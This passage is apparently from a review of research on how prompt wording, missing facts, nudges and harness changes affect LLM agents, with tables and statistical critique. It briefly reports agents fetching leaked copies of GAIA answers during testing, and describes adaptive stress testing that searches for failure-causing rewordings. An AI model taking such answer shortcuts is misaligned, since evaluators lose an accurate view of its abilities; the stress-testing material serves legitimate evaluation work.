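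After round one, the total losses are 10 for the first option and 0 for the second, so the second looks better, but it has a loss of 10 in round two. The totals leave out the order of the losses, which the agent needs to predict the next round.

In the button game, by contrast, each button's odds never changed, so the order of past rewards didn't matter. Counts and averages contained everything an ideal player would need, and they saved the model some arithmetic. The two results are therefore consistent. A summary is safe if it keeps the information the next decision depends on, and the designer has to know the problem well enough to judge whether it does.

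### Additions that help in one place only

Even accurate additions to a prompt can lower performance. In the grid experiments by Yang and colleagues, the model's own strategy summary caused the worst losses, but feedback from the environment could also reduce success. On the 16-by-16 grid, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 94% of episodes with the task description and a request to reason, but in only 64% when the prompt also included feedback on how its actions had changed its state. On a 5-by-5 grid, adding the same kind of feedback reduced the small Qwen model's success rate from 92% to zero.

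With 100 episodes per prompt, these drops are too large to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that extra text draws the model's attention away from relevant information. That cannot fully explain the drops, because adding even more text sometimes improved performance again. The Qwen model, for example, recovered from zero to 63% when the prompt also included rewards. Larger models may be less affected by extra text.

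In *ASK in the Dark*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) tested additions to the prompt of a language model with a smaller role. In their system, ASK+, a conventionally trained policy normally chooses the actions. When that policy is uncertain, the software asks a small language model, whose answer can replace the policy's choice. The researchers tried several prompts in two navigation games and a card game. The figures are for the 2-billion-parameter model and show the success rate for navigation and the share of correct guesses for cards.

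| Prompt | Four rooms | Key and door | Higher or lower card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54% | 89% | 72.6% |
| With derived facts, such as what each move leads to | 55% | 88% | 73.8% |
| With memory of the episode | 55% | 93% | 73.3% |
| With memory and a short rationale | 70% | 93% | 73.6% |

A different prompt did best in each game, and Monteiro and colleagues conclude that no component is best everywhere. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The jump to 70% in the four-room game is substantial, but a gain of four points over 100 episodes could be chance, and the differences in the card game are tiny. The card prompt with derived facts included the odds and a recommended guess, yet accuracy rose by only about one point. The table does support the conclusion that asking for a short rationale helped a lot in one game and made no visible difference in the other two.

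The paper also concludes that prompt design matters more than model size, but it compares only models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to support a general claim.

### Detailed instructions for a long job

Advice worked better in a test with much stronger models. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) asked coding agents to convert data from eight published studies of mouse brains into a common format. The agents received each study's data, original code and paper. Small mistakes, such as leaving out the wrong trials, can spoil the result without causing an error message.

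In early tests, agents often guessed what a variable meant from its name and skipped basic checks, such as checking the number of trials against the paper. The researchers therefore wrote a long "maximal" prompt that required the agent to inspect the code, data and methods, record its findings in a worksheet, compare sources, and convert a small sample before the rest. They later compared this prompt with a minimal prompt, which gave only the task and the output format, and with a revised maximal prompt that addressed the failures they had seen.

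Better prompts and newer models both raised scores significantly. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with the revised prompt, averaged 91%, but some conversions still contained errors. Each condition had only 24 runs, three for each dataset. AI judges scored the conversions, with the researchers' own solutions for comparison. When the researchers instead compared properties of the finished data, such as the number of trials, the trends were similar, but only one of the differences was statistically significant.

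The researchers wrote the revised prompt after seeing agents fail and appear to have tested it on the same eight datasets, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new data. This is less of a concern for the long prompt's advantage over the minimal one, because they had developed the long prompt mainly on one dataset.

### The same facts with different strategies

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They gave four language models 50 planning problems, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. Ten had no solution. Each prompt described the starting situation, the goal and what every action requires and does. Software checked each step against an exact model of the problem that the language model could not see.

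In the first part of the experiment, the model wrote a complete plan in advance. The researchers compared six prompting strategies, and these are the success rates on the 40 solvable problems, in percent:

| Strategy | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the plan directly | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25 | 45 |
| Reason step by step first | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
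| Sketch subgoals first | 17.5 | 75 | 22.5 | 65 |
| List constraints first | 20 | 57.5 | 20 | 57.5 |
| Draft, criticise, revise | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50 |
| Search over partial plans | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15 | 35 |

No strategy was reliably best. Prompting the model to reason first helped three of the four models. Tree of Thoughts, the search strategy, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and did worse with three of the four. Success rates varied more between models (17% to 61%, averaged over strategies) than between strategies (28% to 48%, averaged over models).

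No gain over a direct request remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only 40 problems, a gain had to reach 25 points to be significant. GPT-4o's improvement from 57.5% to 77.5% would be very useful if real, but the experiment was too small to tell. Each setup also ran only once, and the models are older and were not trained for long reasoning.

In the second part, the models acted as language-model policies, and any forbidden action ended the attempt. Every model did worse than when it planned in advance, and the best result was 40%. The prompt advised agents to look up the current state when unsure, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Forbidden actions ended about two thirds of the attempts on solvable problems. The prompt also explained how to report that a problem had no solution, but agents did this in only 10 of 120 attempts on unsolvable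 problems. No version of the prompt left out these hints for comparison, so they may have had some effect, but they clearly did not produce the behaviour they described.

### Do the studies conflict?

Wiedmann and colleagues found that information mattered more than the model in their scientific tasks. This is compatible with Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' finding that the model mattered more than the prompting strategy, because their planning study never varied the facts given to the model. In the scientific tasks, the closest equivalents to prompting strategies were the reasoning and verification settings. Both settings had much smaller effects than the model on two tasks, and on the third, the model and both settings all had small effects.

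Whether the model or the prompt matters more also depends on which models and prompts a study includes, so a claim either way means little without that list. The planning study paired a stronger and a weaker model from each company, which made the differences between models large. If we keep only the two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the prompt matters more. Their averages over the six strategies are 61% and 52.5%, less than 9 points apart, while the strategies range from 39% to 70%.

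Instructions to check the work barely helped in the scientific tasks, but a long set of working instructions did help with the neuroscience data. One possible reason is that the neuroscience prompt named particular checks and required a written record of them, whereas "verify your answer" leaves the agent to decide what counts as verification. The reminder that got GPT-4 to write out its reasoning in the button game fits this explanation, as does the unheeded advice to look up the state "when unsure". But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and scoring, so this remains a guess. Researchers could test it by giving the same agents the same facts and comparing general advice with a list of specific checks.

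## Does the wording matter when the information stays the same?

Rewording a prompt is a fairer test of how well a model reads than leaving out a rule, because the reworded prompt still contains everything the model needs.

### Five rewordings of each task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench (tau-bench). GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files or several steps of reasoning, and answers must match the correct ones exactly, apart from some formatting. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a customer, changes bookings and issues refunds, and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The study kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier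 audit had found errors in the other 24.

GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task instruction. In the version behind the main results, it imitated hurried typing, with typos, abbreviations, missing capitals and sentence fragments. The test therefore covers tolerance of messy writing as well as different phrasing. The researchers then calculated a prompt-robustness ratio for each model:

R = min(A_para / A₀, 1)

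A₀ is the model's accuracy with the original instructions, and A_para is its accuracy with the rewordings. A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 48% has a ratio of 0.8. The ratio is capped at 1, even if the model does better with the rewordings.

This experiment changes only the wording of what a user would type, so it can't show how much the phrasing of the system prompt matters, such as the wording of the airline's refund policy. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, and the researchers told it to keep the same style in its later messages.

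The rewordings do not always preserve the information either. In one GAIA-style example in the paper, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. One rewording is "whats the population of paris according to recent census data". This names Paris, which the agent would otherwise have to work out in two steps, and changes "most recent" to "recent". The only filters the paper describes remove formatting leftovers and rewordings shorter than ten characters, so similar changes could have gone undetected and affected the results in either direction.

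### Results for individual models

The table shows seven of the models in order of release. The figures come from the study's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, including its pages on GAIA, Google's models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. Some of the ratios are derived from the tracker's averages over the two benchmarks.

| Model | Released | GAIA accuracy | GAIA ratio | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench ratio |
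|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.66 | 20.5% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.82 | 71.8% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.69 | 59.0% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.73 | 60.3% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.86 | 82.1% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 79.5% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.88 | 80.8% | 0.9 |

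Across all 15 models, the GAIA ratios run from 0.66 to 1.00 with a median of 0.82, so the typical model lost about 18% of its successes when the questions were reworded. Accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness, since the ratio ranges from 0.77 to 0.96 even among the four most accurate models on GAIA.

Even in the worst case, a ratio of 0.66, the model kept two thirds of its successes. By comparison, Claude 3 Opus lost almost nine tenths of its successes in the household game when its prompt contained two mismatched worked examples.

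The same models were less affected by changes to the format of their data. In a separate test, the researchers renamed fields, rewrote dates and changed the layout of what the tools returned, without changing the content. On GAIA, every model kept at least 91% of its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents can handle altered tools, and even tools that fail at random, but do worse when a request is rephrased.

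They also found that rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. Their explanation is that an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so it still tends to choose the right one after a slight misreading. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps then build on the mistake.

There are at least two other possible explanations. First, a GAIA agent has to work with the question as written, but an airline agent can ask the customer about anything the rewording left unclear. Second, copies of GAIA's questions are on the web, so a model may have been trained on the original wording and lose that advantage when the wording changes. The researchers blocked the best-known copies during the test, after finding that agents sometimes went straight to them for the answers, but a model could still use what it learned from those copies in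 training.

The τ-bench ratios come from few runs. The tracker lists GPT-5.2's ratio as 0.872. Combined with the model's accuracy of 60.3%, this matches a drop from 47 successes to 41 out of 78 runs. That would be three runs per task, although the paper's protocol specifies five. A difference of six successes could well be due to chance, and so could most of the differences in the last column.

### What the ratio hides

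Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time with the original wording. Four rewordings also give 80%, but a fifth gives 40%. The average over the rewordings is 72%, so the ratio is 72/80 = 0.90. A second agent that also scores 80% with the original wording, but 72% with every rewording, has the same ratio. Wording hardly matters for the second agent, but the first fails three times as often for anyone who uses the fifth wording, and that person has no way to know it.

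Reporting the result for the worst wording as well would distinguish the two agents, whose worst-case ratios are 0.50 and 0.90. But the lowest of several scores is partly due to chance. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time whatever the wording, and each of five rewordings gets ten runs, the lowest score will average around 65%. A worst-case figure is useful only if each wording gets many more than ten runs.

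Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If rewording the prompt makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the ratio is exactly 1, even though the outcome changed on 20 tasks.

An agent can have a high ratio and still solve few tasks. Claude 3 Haiku has a perfect ratio on τ-bench, but it solved only a fifth of the tasks with their original wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro is more sensitive to rewording by this measure, yet it still solves about 69% of the reworded tasks. For someone choosing between them, accuracy on the reworded tasks matters more than the ratio.

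The cap biases scores slightly downward. When rewording has no effect on an agent, chance will put its uncapped ratio slightly above 1 about half the time and slightly below 1 the other half. The cap lowers the ratios above 1 to exactly 1 but leaves the others unchanged. If chance typically moves the ratio by 0.05, such an agent will average about 0.98, so a score just below 1 is no evidence of sensitivity to wording.

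### Defaults and suggestions

A prompt can present the same options and payoffs in different ways. Behavioural economists call a change of this kind, such as marking one option as the default, a "nudge". *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compares how nudges affected eight language models with how they affected people who had played the same games in an earlier experiment.

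The player chooses one of several baskets, each with a hidden number of prizes of each type. If prize A is worth 19 points and prize B 11, a basket with eight As and three Bs is worth 19 × 8 + 11 × 3 = 185 points. Before choosing, the player can reveal any of the hidden numbers, usually for two points each. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and playing optimally earns about 184.

In one version of the game, players could accept or decline a default basket. People ended up with that basket 51% of the time when it had no label and 88% of the time when it was labeled the default. With the label, GPT-3.5 Turbo took it 99% of the time, and GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it essentially always. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate.

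Taking the default was a good strategy in this game, though, because the default was always the basket with the most prizes in total. People earned 161 points without the label and 175 with it. The models that always accepted the default earned just under 180, so their "hypersensitivity" didn't lower their scores on average. They would presumably have accepted a bad default just as readily, and most of them did take the default in the games where another basket was better.

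The models' response to suggestions is stronger evidence of a weakness. At the start of some games, a message recommended a basket that the software had picked at random, and revealed its largest number for free. People chose that basket 37% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 62% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 99% (Claude 3 Haiku). People earned about the same with a suggestion (172 points) as without one (171). GPT-4o also earned 171 points without a suggestion, but no model earned more than 159 with one.

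The message revealed a number as well as changing the wording. Some extra interest in the recommended basket is reasonable, but it is hard to say how much. People are a useful comparison because they saw the same number and mostly went on to choose something else.

However, the paper's title is too broad for its results. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, people switched to the new basket 34% of the time. Most models switched more often, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched only 13% and 15% of the time, respectively. Cherep and colleagues also tried asking the models to reason first and showing them 12 games played by people. The human examples made some models search for information more like people do, but neither method removed the sensitivity to nudges.

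Defaults and recommendations matter more than typos for an agent that shops or books travel, because websites are full of them and the people who write them may want the agent to choose badly.

### Separating purpose from phrasing

A good agent responds to what the user wants, regardless of how the user words it. A test should measure both responsiveness to the request and robustness to rewording, because an agent that ignored its instructions altogether would be perfectly robust. Variance decomposition, a standard statistical method, measures both.

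The tester writes instructions for several different purposes, with several phrasings of each, and records some measure Y of what the agent does. The total variance of Y then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | purpose]) + E[Var(Y | purpose)]

The first part is the variance between the average results for different purposes, which should be large. The second is the average variance among results for the same purpose, which should be small.

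Suppose two agents book flights, and the instructions sometimes ask for the cheapest flight and sometimes for the fastest. Each instruction comes in three phrasings, and Y is the ticket price in dollars.

| | Cheapest, three phrasings | Fastest, three phrasings | Variance from purpose | Variance from phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 90, 100, 110 | 280, 300, 320 | 10,000 | 167 |
| Agent 2 | 100, 200, 300 | 200, 300, 400 | 2,500 | 6,667 |

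The total variance is similar for the two agents, at about 10,200 and 9,200, but phrasing accounts for less than 2% of it for agent 1 and 73% for agent 2. With agent 2, the wording of a request may lead someone who wants the cheapest flight to pay $300, or someone who wants the fastest to get a $200 flight.

In practice, the second part also includes variation between runs of the same phrasing. To separate this from differences between phrasings, the tester has to run each phrasing several times. Without the repeats, an erratic agent looks like one that is sensitive to wording.

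This noise can easily obscure the results of a small experiment. *In other words*, a write-up of a five-day project, describes an attempt to find out whether models behave differently when alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, are reworded. Almost every combination of test, model and type of rewording gave inconsistent results. The participants still think rewording had a measurable effect, even on leading models, but such noisy data support that only weakly.

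The method also relies on someone judging which instructions share a purpose. "Find me a cheap flight" and "find me the cheapest flight" are worded similarly, but an agent may be right to treat them differently, because only the second requires the lowest fare.

### Searching for the worst wording

Five rewordings are enough to estimate an average but not to find a rare failure. If 2% of all reasonable rewordings make an agent fail, five random ones have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of including at least one that does. A tester would need 149 random rewordings to have a 95% chance of finding one.

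Adaptive stress testing looks for such cases deliberately. A search program builds rewordings through small edits, such as swapping two sentences or replacing a word with a synonym, instead of drawing them at random. After each edit, it runs the agent and assigns a higher score the worse the agent does or the less certain it seems. The program then uses more of its runs on the edits that have scored highest so far and combines them with new ones, while still trying others from time to time. GPT-4 struggled with the same balance in the button game, but here the program is rewarded when the agent fails.

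Suppose swapping the sentences of a booking request lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 70%, and replacing "departing" with "leaving" has no effect. The program will try further edits mostly on the version with the swapped sentences. It may find that swapping the sentences and abbreviating the date together lower the rate to 30%, a combination random sampling would probably have missed.

The result is a list of prompts that the program chose because they cause trouble, so the share of them that fail doesn't measure how often users would run into the problem. Somebody also has to check that the edits preserved the information, because a search rewarded for failures will readily find edits that delete a date or make a request ambiguous.

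Chance is an even bigger problem here than with five rewordings. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time however the task is phrased, and a tester tries 200 rewordings with ten runs each, there is a 72% chance that at least one rewording will appear to cut success to 40% or less. The tester therefore has to test the worst prompts again with fresh runs before concluding that their wording lowered the success rate.

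### How much have newer models improved?

The seven models in the first table include three older models and their successors. On GAIA, the ratio rose from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 to 0.91 for GPT-5.5, from 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.88 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.86 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two increases are probably too large to be due to chance, but the third could be. Rabanser and colleagues describe the progress among the latest models as modest.

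Even that depends on the measure. The newer models are much more accurate, so the same number of lost successes is a smaller share of their total and gives them a better ratio. The next table converts the GAIA ratios into percentage points lost and the increase in the number of failures.

| Model | Success, original wording | Success, reworded | Points lost | Increase in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
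| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 24% | 9 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 57% | 6 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 32% | 14 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 70% | 10 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 43% | 9 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 66% | 11 | 45% |

When the questions were reworded, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost fewer percentage points than their predecessors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three improved when the loss is measured as a proportional increase in failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash's failures rose by almost half because it had so few to start with.

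All three measures are valid, but they suit different purposes. For a user who wants to know how likely a casually typed request is to succeed, the relevant measure is the reworded success rate, which is far higher for the newer models. An engineer trying to eliminate the remaining failures would care more about the share that comes from wording, which has grown in Google's models.

Of the three newer models, GPT-5.5 is the least affected. It lost nothing measurable on τ-bench and 9% of its successes on GAIA. But even the newest models in the tracker date from spring 2026, and the newest model in the nudge experiment, o3-mini, dates from early 2025.

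## Why can a poor prompt cause collapse instead of a small loss?

Messy rewording typically reduced models' successes on GAIA by about a fifth, while mismatched ReAct examples cut Claude 3 Opus from 34 successes to 4. No one has fully explained why some prompts do so much more damage than others, but much of the difference depends on how many steps the task has and whether the agent can recover from a wrong one.

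### The arithmetic of 30 steps

Suppose a task has 30 steps, all of which must be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what happened before. It then completes the task with probability p³⁰, which is 74% if p is 99%, 21% if p is 95%, and 4% if p is 90%. A prompt that lowers p from 99% to 90% would look almost harmless in a one-step test, but it would make the agent fail this task almost every time. On a five-step task, the same change would lower success from 95% to 59%.

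Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a task can be before success falls to some level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 50%, this gives about 69 steps if p is 99%, 14 if it is 95%, and 7 if it is 90%. They use the formula to make the optimistic point that small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks, but it also means that small losses shorten them.

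One test of this used a task that needs no planning. The prompt assigned a number to each word in a set, and the model had to keep a running total as one new word arrived each turn. Most models almost always got the first step right. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

Those models had to answer without reasoning first. GPT-5, which did reason, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Under the formula, that is about 99.99% accuracy per step, so 30 such steps carry almost no risk of an error.

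### When small losses stay small

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error is fatal. Often neither is true.

If errors are concentrated in certain tasks, the agent does better than the formula predicts. Suppose it gets 95% of steps right on average, but 99.9% on the easy half of its tasks and 90.1% on the hard half. It then completes 97% of the easy tasks and 4% of the hard ones, which is 51% overall instead of the predicted 21%.

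The formula can also overestimate success. An agent that always fails the same step of a 30-step task, but gets the other 29 right, never completes the task. Its per-step accuracy is 97%, so the formula, which assumes independent errors, gives a completion rate of 36%.

Being able to recover from mistakes makes an even bigger difference. In the household game, opening the wrong drawer usually just wastes a step. The last column of this table shows what happens if the agent needs 30 right steps but has 40 attempts, and a wrong step uses up only one attempt.

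| Success per step | All 30 must be right | 30 right out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 21% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 4% | Over 99% |
| 75% | Under 1% | 58% |
| 60% | Under 1% | 4% |

Ten spare steps are enough to absorb a drop from 99% to 90%. Collapse can still happen, but now between 90% and 60%. An agent with spare steps may therefore do just as well with a slightly worse prompt but fail almost completely with a much worse one.

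Spare steps help an agent recover from an error only if it does something different on the next try. A random error seldom recurs, but a fault in the prompt is present at every step because the harness keeps sending the same instructions. This is probably a large part of why some prompts cause collapse. *LEAD* (2026) proposes keeping errors correctable in long reasoning tasks by splitting the task into parts and checking a few steps ahead.

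### Faults that the agent cannot correct

**Missing facts.** If the prompt omits a fact that the agent needs and can't discover, the agent will fail however well it does everything else. But the omission does little harm overall if few tasks depend on that fact. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a bug in how the prompt presented the available tools. Fixing it raised accuracy on a test of single responses only from 74.65% to 76.98%.

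**Unsuitable patterns.** The ReAct results suggest that models copy the sequence of steps in an example even when the task needs a different one. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) provides indirect evidence for this, because its agents had learned the sequence in training instead of from an example in the prompt. The researchers reversed the order in which agents had to use certain tools and stated the new order in the documentation, but the agents often kept to the old order and performed much worse. Agents trained by reinforcement learning coped better with smaller changes, such as a new calculation rule, but not with the reversed order.

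**Unusable actions.** If the harness can't parse a model's commands, the score can fall to zero, as GPT-4o's did in the household game. *Orchard* (2026) reports a similar case with agents that fix software bugs. Scale-SWE solved 64% of problems in the harness it was trained for, but its output was invalid in other harnesses and it had no measurable success there.

Format can't explain every such collapse, though. Another agent in the comparison, OpenSWE-32B, fell from 62.4% in its usual harness to 54.9% in a second and 3.6% in a third, even though its output stayed valid. *Orchard*'s own agent, which was trained on examples from two harnesses, stayed between 45.0% and 64.3%. Changing the harness changes the tools as well as the prompt, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the prompt.

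An early mistake stays in the text that the model reads at later steps. To test whether this causes more mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of the model's earlier totals with wrong ones. The more they replaced, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This happened even with models of over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the earlier totals were correct. A likely reason is that models learn in training to continue a text in the most probable way, and after many errors, another error is probable. Worked examples are effective for the same reason.

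This effect matters mostly in tasks where the agent could otherwise have recovered, because if a single mistake is enough to fail the task, later mistakes make no difference.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that did not reason, deleting the history helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Since the leading models now reason before they act, this cause of collapse may matter less now. The experiment doesn't show that a poor prompt starts a chain of errors, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

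### Prompt overfitting in small models

Training can make an agent depend on the format of its prompt, which Aissi and colleagues (2024) called prompt overfitting. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 78 million to 7 billion parameters in two environments. One was a grid with six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". In the other, the agent had to tidy a room by putting objects where they belong.

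They trained the models on the prompt format with line breaks and then tested them on the other three: reordered, with tags, and in prose. These are the success rates of the two largest models in the tidying game:

| Model | Line breaks (trained) | Reordered | Tags | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 90% | 72% | 75% | 79% |
| Flan-T5 2.7B | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% |

In both environments, some smaller models lost more than 30 percentage points. In the tidying game, the largest of these drops came with the prose version, which explained the task more fully than the version used in training.

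These losses are serious but not collapses. One reason may be that the agent could choose only from a list of permitted actions, so it could not write an invalid command. The prompts also left out no facts and contained no examples, which could have misled it. The trained models still did much better than untrained ones on average across the four formats. In one printed episode, a model given an unfamiliar format switched back and forth between two actions four times before finding the right ones and finishing the task.

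The researchers also compared the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Different situations written in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99, while the same situation written in two formats averaged only 0.38 to 0.54, depending on the model. The representations reflected the format more than the content.

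Representations that group prompts by format are not enough to cause overfitting. When the researchers trained the models on all four formats, success became much more even across formats in most cases, while the similarities between representations hardly changed.

Their remedy was a contrastive loss, an extra penalty during training that pulls together representations of the same situation:

Penalty = max(0, d(same situation, two formats) − d(two situations, same format) + 1)

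Here d is the squared distance between two representations. If d is 4 for the same situation in two formats, and 1 for two different situations in one format, the penalty is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. The penalty is zero when the first distance is at least 1 less than the second. The agent still practised only with the line-break format, but the penalty used all four formats. The table shows average success over the four formats.

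| Model and environment | Untrained | One format | All four formats | One format with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78M, tidying | 28% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| 780M, tidying | 38% | 83% | 87% | 89% |
| 78M, grid | 25% | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| 780M, grid | 41% | 63% | 85% | 82% |

Most of the improvement also came from simply practising with all four formats. The penalty helped more clearly in the tidying game when the models were given a fifth format they had never seen. Compared with practice on all four formats, it raised success from 77% to 92% for the 78M model and from 80% to 86% for the 780M model.

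Later evidence on this kind of remedy is less encouraging. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared several training methods on four models. A different contrastive method did not reliably reduce how much the result on a given example varied with the phrasing. Resolving conflicts between phrasings did help. These conflicts affected 57% of the trained weights, which at least two phrasings of the same task pushed in opposite directions. The tests did not involve agents, so they don't show whether the original remedy would still work for larger agents.

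### Do larger trained agents overfit too?

The closest test at a larger scale is in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* by Bai, Song and colleagues (2026). They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to do office and computer tasks in one harness, then tested it in others. They varied five parts of the harness: the system prompt, the tools' names, the format of the results, the amount of history and the required workflow. Three versions of each gave 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They trained a second agent on 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of versions appeared equally often. The table shows both agents' scores out of 100.

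| Agent | Original harness | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Trained on 18 combinations | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for coding agents, and neither agent had trained on it. The first agent lost about 12 points on the unseen combinations but still beat the untrained model, which scored 34.8. Some changes made the task harder, such as giving tools meaningless names, but difficulty alone can't explain the loss, because the second agent did almost as well on the unseen combinations as on the original harness. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from the system prompt, because the other parts changed too.

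Other results suggest that training on one setup doesn't always make an agent fragile. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training on a single harness improved an agent's results on two unfamiliar ones by 3.3 and 4.6 points over the untrained model. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) tested the effect of cutting a long prompt to a single line. The untrained model's rate of safe success fell from 61.65% to 57.95%, but the trained model's fell only from 97.63% to 97.39%, presumably because it had learned most of what was in the long prompt.

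Developers now account for overfitting when they train models. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that got worse when the harness rearranged their history, and recommends training on several harnesses. According to *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), training with more tool command formats made the model better at following new ones, but its accuracy at following them still ranged from 83% to 98% across five coding environments.

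### Does extra text inform the model or remind it?

If missing facts cause collapse, adding text that supplies them should help. But extra text might also help by restating what the model could already have worked out. Chen and Chen (2026) used placebos to distinguish these possibilities in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*.

At each decision in the household game, the model rated four possible actions and took the one with the highest rating. Only a short note beside each action differed between conditions. In the main condition, the note was the model's own prediction of that action's outcome. In other conditions, it was neutral text of the same length, a prediction about one of the other actions, or the real outcome. An exact planner identified the best action at each of 1,590 decisions, and the table shows how often each model chose it.

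| Note | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Prediction about another action | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| Real outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The models did use the notes, since wrong notes made their choices worse and true notes made them better. But notes containing their own predictions worked no better than neutral text. Llama predicted success for 86% of impossible actions. The two larger models recognised most impossible actions, but mainly those they would have ranked last anyway. Llama chose the best action 72.6% of the time with Qwen's predictions, compared with 66.5% with its own.

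Real outcomes helped most when the best action was to look somewhere new, such as inside a closed drawer, since a model can't find out what is there by writing more. In these cases, real outcomes raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points, while the models' own predictions changed it by between −3 and +2 points.

The results were different over whole episodes. Qwen solved 81.3% of 134 games without notes and 90.3% with its own predictions, close to the 88.8% it solved with real outcomes. But when it followed a prediction that the object was in a new place, the object was missing two thirds of the time. Notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place raised success to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions worked mostly as reminders, so the model didn't have to search a long history. Qwen also returned less often to places it had already visited when it had the predictions.

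The evidence for reminders comes mainly from Qwen. Gemma gained 6 points from its own predictions but only 1.5 from repeated observations, and the 1.5-point gain could be due to chance. The researchers also did not test neutral text over whole episodes, so some of the gain may have come from having any note at all. Reminders can also do harm, as the model's own summary did in the grid experiment by Yang and colleagues.

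The same study shows how much the ability to recover from mistakes matters. Notes about the wrong action lowered Qwen's accuracy per decision from 85.3% to 78.2%. If every mistake were fatal, an episode of 17 decisions would succeed about 7% of the time at the higher accuracy and 2% at the lower. In the actual games, success fell only from 81.3% to 76.1%, and the average episode grew from 17.3 to 20.8 steps. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured accuracy on a separate set of decisions. But most mistakes in this game do little harm. On average, a permitted but suboptimal action added only 1.5 steps to the shortest solution.

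## Does the prompt matter less when a planner chooses the actions?

When a planner chooses the actions and a language model only supplies estimates or writes out the rules of a game, a poor prompt does harm only if it leads the planner to choose a worse action. This has limited the damage in most tests so far, but a prompt that omits a decisive fact can still ruin the result.

### Searching a house for an object

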